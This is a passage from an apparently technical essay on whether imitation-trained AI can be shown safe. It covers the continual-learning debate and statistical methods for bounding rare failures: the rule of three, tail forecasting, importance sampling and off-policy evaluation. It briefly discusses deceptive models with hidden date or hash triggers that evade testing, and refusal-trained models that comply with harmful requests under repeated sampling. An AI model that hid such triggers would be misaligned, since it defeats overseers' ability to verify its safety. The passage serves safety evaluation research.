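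Byrnes (2026) later gave a fuller argument in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. He accepts that an ideal learner with unlimited computation would consider every program and converge on AlphaZero's own learning algorithm. But training a real network selects only among the functions it can compute. Once frozen, the network would have to reproduce, using only its temporary activity, what another system achieves by changing its parameters over millions of steps. In the proofs' terms, this is a failure of realizability, because the set of candidates may contain no policy that learns as people do.

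Commenters objected that a language model can write notes and read them later, so it doesn't have to do all its learning in one pass through the network. Byrnes answered with another thought experiment, in which developers remove all trace of linear algebra from the training text, then put a textbook on the subject into the context. A human student changes while reading, but he predicts that the model could not build on the textbook, because understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrices first, and the network has only a limited number of layers in which to do both. He expects that the model's own notes would be just as unintelligible to it as the textbook.

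One commenter replied that the model could learn to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that each pass starts from a better summary. Another thought the argument shows a limit of the transformer, the standard design for language models, rather than of imitation, because a network of a given depth can carry out only so many learning steps in one pass, whatever its training goal.

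The linear algebra experiment would be a fair test, but nobody in the discussion knew of anyone who had run it. Successes on ordinary tasks won't settle whether Byrnes is right, because he doesn't count mixing familiar ideas in new ways as learning. When a commenter pointed out that models now complete programming tasks that take people eight hours, he answered that a person who had read as much code as the models have could do the same without learning anything. Results from models trained for reward don't settle it either, since his claim is about imitation. He doesn't conclude that language models are unintelligent or that they can't lead to superintelligence.

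### Adding learning after deployment

If a frozen imitator learns too little, developers could let it keep updating its parameters. Byrnes argued that this would solve the ability problem but give up the argument for safety, because the resulting system would be shaped partly by imitation and partly by whatever drives the later learning. He gave the example of a Pac-Man program trained to imitate people who were always kind to the ghosts. If the program then keeps learning by maximising its score, it will soon stop being kind to them.

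Wyeth answered that he didn't want a second objective. He had in mind a model trained only to imitate people, including how they learn. While it worked, it would change its own parameters using a learning rule it had acquired by copying people. He conceded that present methods are not faithful enough for his plan.

Byrnes took this to mean that developers would start with a family of learning algorithms, one of which matches how a particular person learns, and search for the right one. He doubted that this was practical. Even ambitious searches for learning algorithms, he said, choose among possibilities that take only about 100 bits to specify, far less than the information in an algorithm's source code. And if the search did succeed, he saw no need for the rest of Wyeth's plan, because developers could run a million copies of the person at a hundred times normal speed and have them work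 on AI safety, which is close to what Cohen proposed in 2019.

Wyeth agreed that this would be powerful, but expected such copies to be much less capable than other AI systems that developers could build more easily. He also pointed out that a copy might have to run for the equivalent of a thousand years, and since nobody has lived that long, it isn't clear what a faithful imitation would do.

Byrnes's objection seems right about reward-driven learning. A KL penalty that keeps such a learner close to the original imitator would not restore the safety argument, because the learner could exploit the imitator's uncertainty in new situations, as the silent teacher did. Wyeth's version still judges the model by a human standard, since the right comparison is with the same people after the same experiences. But developers can make that comparison only for experiences that somebody has had, and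 a model that learns quickly would soon go beyond them.

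## How much data is needed to judge a frozen model

Developers who freeze a model can test the same model they deploy. If it kept learning, each test result would apply to an earlier version. But showing that a model is safe can take far more data than fitting it.

If each recorded decision rules out half of the remaining candidate policies, about ten decisions are enough to pick a clerk's true policy out of a thousand. But the developers can't be sure that the true policy was among the thousand. To convince someone who doubts that it was, they have to let the frozen model act and count its failures. They can't use the original ten decisions as a test, because they chose the model for agreeing with those decisions.

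### The rule of three

Suppose the model fails with probability *p* at each action, independently of its other actions. The chance of *n* actions without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean test, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The last line uses the approximation ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* for small *p*. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. By this rule, about 3 million failure-free actions bound the failure rate at one in a million.

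A thousand copies that each take 10,000 actions a day take 10 million in total. At one failure per million actions, they would fail 10 times a day. The table shows how long these copies would have to be tested without a failure to meet stricter standards.

| Standard to show with 95% confidence | Failure rate needed | Clean test actions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 10 failures a day on average | 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
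| At most one failure a day on average | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| At most one failure a year on average | 1 in 3.65 billion | 11 billion |
| At most a 1% chance of any failure in a year | 1 in 365 billion | 1.1 trillion |

The test in the last row would keep the same thousand copies busy for 300 years.

The 95% confidence level means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than one time in 20, not that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being below the bound. If developers test 20 models that all fail on average once in a million actions, about one of them will get through 3 million actions without a failure, and they will want to release that one. If a model fails during the test and the developers retrain it, they must start counting again because it is a new model. They can instead keep the old model and accept a looser bound, about 4.7/*n*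 after one failure and 6.3/*n* after two.

### Shared flaws and changing inputs

The rule assumes independent trials, but copies of one model are far from independent. If a thousand copies receive the same input and approve the same payment, the developers learn little more than they would from one copy.

Suppose the 3 million test actions come from 300 sessions of 10,000 actions each, and a fault depends on something fixed within each session, such as the client's identity. The developers then have only 300 independent trials. The bound is 3/300, so the fault could still occur in up to one session in a hundred.

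Shared flaws also make failures happen at the same time. An average of 10 failures a day could mean 3,650 failures on one day of the year and none on the others, which may be much worse if people can repair only a few at a time. If a date after the test triggers the fault, passing the test is no evidence that the fault is absent.

The inputs must also come from the same distribution in testing and in use. A model that always fails in a situation that comes up once in 10 million test actions has about a 74% chance of passing the 3-million-action test. If that situation comes up once in a thousand actions after deployment, the thousand copies will fail 10,000 times a day.

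### The human failure rate

The safety standard for imitators is relative to the demonstrator, so judging a model requires the demonstrator's failure rate as well as a bound on the model's. A model that pays a fraudulent invoice once in a million actions does so a tenth as often as a clerk who pays one every 100,000 actions, but a thousand times as often as a clerk who pays one every billion.

Rare human failures are as hard to measure as rare model failures, and people produce data more slowly. A household that takes 10,000 actions a day needs 300 days to produce 3 million. If it never fails in that time, its true failure rate could be zero, so no finite test can show that the model is at least as safe.

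A failure by the household would help. If the household failed once in 3 million actions, the 95% lower bound on its failure rate would be about one in 58 million. If the model then completed 175 million actions without a failure, developers could conclude with about 90% combined confidence that its failure rate is no higher than the household's. For familiar harms such as traffic accidents, developers can instead estimate the human rate from public records of many people. Such records are less useful for a household chosen because it is unusually careful.

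### How average log loss hides rare faults

Counting failures takes so many trials that developers may prefer to measure the average log loss, which every recorded action helps to estimate. But a rare fault barely changes this average.

Suppose that in one context per million, the model gives the human's action a probability of 1/1,000 when it should give 1/2. The log loss in that context rises by about 6.2 nats, from ln 2 to ln 1,000. Averaged over all contexts, the increase is only about 0.000006 nats per action. But if the rest of the probability goes to deleting the ledger, the thousand copies will delete about 10 ledgers a day.

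Random variation would hide such a small change. If the log loss typically varies by about 1 nat between actions, the developers need roughly 26 billion recorded actions for the standard error of the average to be as small as the fault's effect. Comparing two models on the same actions removes most of this noise, but it helps only if one of them predicts correctly in the rare context.

Training minimises the same average, so it does little to remove the fault either. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that a deployed system may receive many more inputs than it did in training. They argue that if even one occurrence of some behaviour would be catastrophic, developers can't rely on training to make it rare enough.

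### Freezing when the posterior entropy is low

In the discussion of *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen suggested deploying the model once the entropy of the posterior is low enough. But the entropy can be extremely low even when the model is wrong.

The clerk approves 80% of requests, while the earlier candidates approve 90%, 70% and 50% and have prior weights of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. After 1,000 decisions, 800 of them approvals, the posterior entropy is only about a millionth of a bit, because nearly all the weight is on the 70% candidate, even though that candidate is wrong.

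Low entropy can also be misleading when the true policy is one of the candidates. Suppose the clerk approves every payment except those with a certain fraud warning, which appears on one payment in a million. One candidate omits this exception and has a prior weight of 0.999, and the true policy has the remaining 0.001. The entropy is then 0.011 bits before the first recorded decision, and it stays there until the first warning appears. A developer who treats 0.011 bits as low enough would freeze the wrong policy immediately.

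The entropy is only as reliable as the prior. If true policies occurred as often as their prior weights imply, a candidate with 99.9% of the posterior weight would be right 99.9% of the time. Nobody knows how to choose a prior that meets this condition for a household.

The opposite error can occur when two candidates behave almost identically. They can share the weight forever, which keeps the entropy high even though either would be safe to freeze. Neural networks have many such duplicates. Ten interchangeable units in one layer have about 3.6 million possible orders, all of which give the same behaviour, and this can add nearly 22 bits of entropy over the parameters. Developers would have to measure the entropy over behaviour instead, and the result would then depend on which situations they include.

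### Testing chosen situations

Developers can construct a rare situation instead of waiting for it to occur. If they present the fraud warning to the model in 3,000 independent variations and it never fails, its failure rate in that situation is at most about one in a thousand. The situation comes up once in a million payments, so it adds at most about one failure per billion payments. Waiting for the warning to appear 3,000 times would take 3 billion payments.

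This calculation requires the developers to know how often the situation comes up and to vary it as it will vary in real life. It also covers only the situations they thought of. They can extend the list by red-teaming, in which people or programs search for inputs that make a model misbehave, but when a search finds none, they still have no estimate of what it missed. Wu and Hilton note that training a model against inputs found by one search method generally protects it only weakly against inputs found by another.

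Testing each situation once is not enough to judge a model that picks its outputs at random. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five language models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most probable answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it had complied at least once with 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

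Some of this increase may come from errors by the model that judged the answers. A judge that mislabels one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful would wrongly flag about 63% of requests at least once. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A test for one-in-a-million failures needs a judge that errs less often than that, or people to check every answer it flags.

The wording of a request also affects how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one question about making somebody feel inferior, rephrasing raised Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

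### Forecasting rare failures from common ones

Developers can often calculate the probability a frozen model gives to a particular output, and that probability is evidence about the model even if the output never appears in the test. If the clerk's copy gives "delete the ledger" a probability of one in a million in an ordinary situation, developers can find this with a single calculation, whereas estimating it by counting deletions would take millions of trials.

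In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these probabilities to predict the worst case in a much larger set of queries. They calculate the probability of the bad output for each test query, fit a curve to the ten highest and extend it. They assume that the distribution has a Gumbel tail, a standard shape for which −log *p* shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold.

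For example, suppose the worst 1 in 100 queries have a probability of at least 10⁻⁸ and the worst 1 in 1,000 have at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. Shrinking it by a quarter twice more gives about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 queries should have a probability of about 1 in 2,400.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on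 average.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the method predicted whether some query would elicit the behaviour more than half the time, and 75% of its predictions were correct.

The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and that the ten worst test queries are enough to estimate the shape of the tail. Jones and colleagues checked it only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test. It should work best for faults that grow gradually more likely from one query to the next. A model that behaves perfectly until it sees a certain date produces no near misses to extrapolate from.

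### Estimating very small probabilities

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare failure by making it more common and correcting for the change. Suppose a model fails on one input in a million. If developers draw a thousand inputs from a distribution that makes every failing input 100,000 times as likely, they will see about 100 failures. They count each as 1/100,000 of a failure, which gives a total of about 0.001 failures in a thousand inputs, or one in a million.

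The difficulty is finding the altered distribution. If it leaves out an important way of failing, the estimate will usually be too low, and the developers may see no sign of this.

Wu and Hilton compared such methods on three very small language models. The inputs were random strings from eight specified distributions, and a "failure" meant that the model's top choice for the next token was a particular unlikely one. They found the true probabilities of failure by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. These probabilities ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method was allowed only 65,536 runs.

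One of their methods, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), doesn't need to find a failing input. It records the network's internal activity for many inputs and splits each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

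Importance sampling did better than QLD in this comparison, but Wu and Hilton had first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which developers who need an estimate don't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison with a score that doesn't need this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned zero. QLD never returned zero but tended to estimate too high.

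Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones, much as nine successive steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a one-in-a-billion chance overall. Its estimates were less biased than QLD's but varied more. It generally scored better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, while QLD scored better when underestimates were penalized much more. Developers deciding whether to release a model should probably prefer the score that penalizes underestimates more, since the most dangerous error is to estimate a probability of zero for something that can happen.

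When a language model works through a task, its chance of failure also depends on the random sampling of its output. Angell and colleagues estimate that chance for a fixed request by adjusting the model's internal activity to make it less safe, sampling from the altered model and reweighting the answers. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. But 10,000 samples can check only probabilities down to about one in 10,000, so their estimate of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 is unverified.

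In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) altered the model's parameters instead. They tested this on over 300 events whose probabilities they could establish separately, some as rare as one in a billion. For GPT-2 events rarer than one in 10 million, 95% of repeated estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the truth on average. Each estimate used only 128 samples once the altered model was ready. This is impressive, but the models were small, and events simple enough to verify may be easier to estimate than the gradual ruin of a client's accounts. Small differences between the original and altered models also multiply with every token, so the estimates can become unstable over long tasks.

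Sampling can't reveal a failure whose trigger is computationally hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random. No search would find the trigger if a deceptive model used one like this, so they hope for methods that analyze the network's internal workings. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes such a method for simple networks with random parameters. It was the most accurate method tested for probabilities too small to show up in the samples, while plain sampling did worse than always estimating zero. The method is only a first step, because trained networks have much more structure than random ones.

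### Evaluating the model from the household's log

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would do from a log of another policy's actions. If the household's log consists of many separate episodes, developers can reweight each by how much more or less likely the model would have been to take the same actions:

estimated failure rate = average of [π_model(a₁ | h₁) ÷ π_household(a₁ | h₁)] × … × [π_model(a_H | h_H) ÷ π_household(a_H | h_H)] × *F*

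where *F* is 1 if the episode ended in failure and 0 otherwise. The environment's probabilities cancel, as they did in Bayes' rule, so the developers don't need a simulator.

The ratios multiply, so the estimate is very noisy for long episodes. Suppose the clerk approves 80% of requests and the model 90%. Each approval multiplies an episode's weight by 1.125 and each refusal by 0.5, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.0625 per action. After 100 actions that average is about 430, so 10,000 recorded episodes are worth only about 23. After 200 actions it is over 180,000, and the same log is worth less than one episode.

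The formula also requires the household's true probabilities, which are what the developers were trying to estimate. It works only if the household sometimes takes every action that the model might take. If the model sometimes deletes the ledger and the household never does, the logs contain no record of what follows, and the deletions add nothing to the estimated failure rate. Off-policy evaluation is therefore least useful for the failures that matter most here, and better suited to questions such as whether approving slightly more requests would lead to more complaints.

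Angell and colleagues propose a related calculation for long conversations. It samples from the altered model and uses another model to play the user, so it can include actions missing from the log. But the result then depends on how realistic the simulated user is, and they did not test it.

### Bounds from a prior and a posterior

Developers can use the original log as a test after all if they correct for having chosen the model to fit it. Assume again that people are deterministic and that the recorded cases are independent. A bad candidate may match all *n* cases by luck, and the more candidates there are, the more likely it is that one of them does. To allow for this, divide the 5% chance of error among the candidates in proportion to their prior weights. For a candidate with prior weight *v*, the rule of three becomes

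error rate ≤ [3 + ln(1/*v*)] ÷ *n*

This doesn't assume that the true policy is a candidate. A 100-bit program has a prior weight of about 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the bound is about 72/*n*. Reusing the log therefore takes 24 times as many cases as a fresh test. For a trillion-bit program, bounding the error rate at one in a million would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ cases.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea to a program that draws its policy from the posterior. The term ln(1/*v*) becomes the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior, which is smaller when many candidates still share the weight. If 2⁴⁰ programs of 100 bits each fit equally well, the divergence corresponds to 60 bits instead of 100. However, the bound covers only the average error of those programs, so one of them could be much worse than the average.

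These bounds put an upper limit on how often the model disagrees with the household in cases like the recorded ones. They don't distinguish harmless disagreements from disastrous ones, and they don't apply to new kinds of cases.

If the true policy is a candidate and the prior is reasonable, developers can use the posterior to calculate the probability that the frozen model is wrong in a new situation. They add up the weights of all the candidates that disagree with the model there. For the travel agency's fourth client, the total is 80/81, and developers can calculate this without testing the model. But for the clerk who approves 80% of requests, the total is close to zero, because the true policy is not a candidate.
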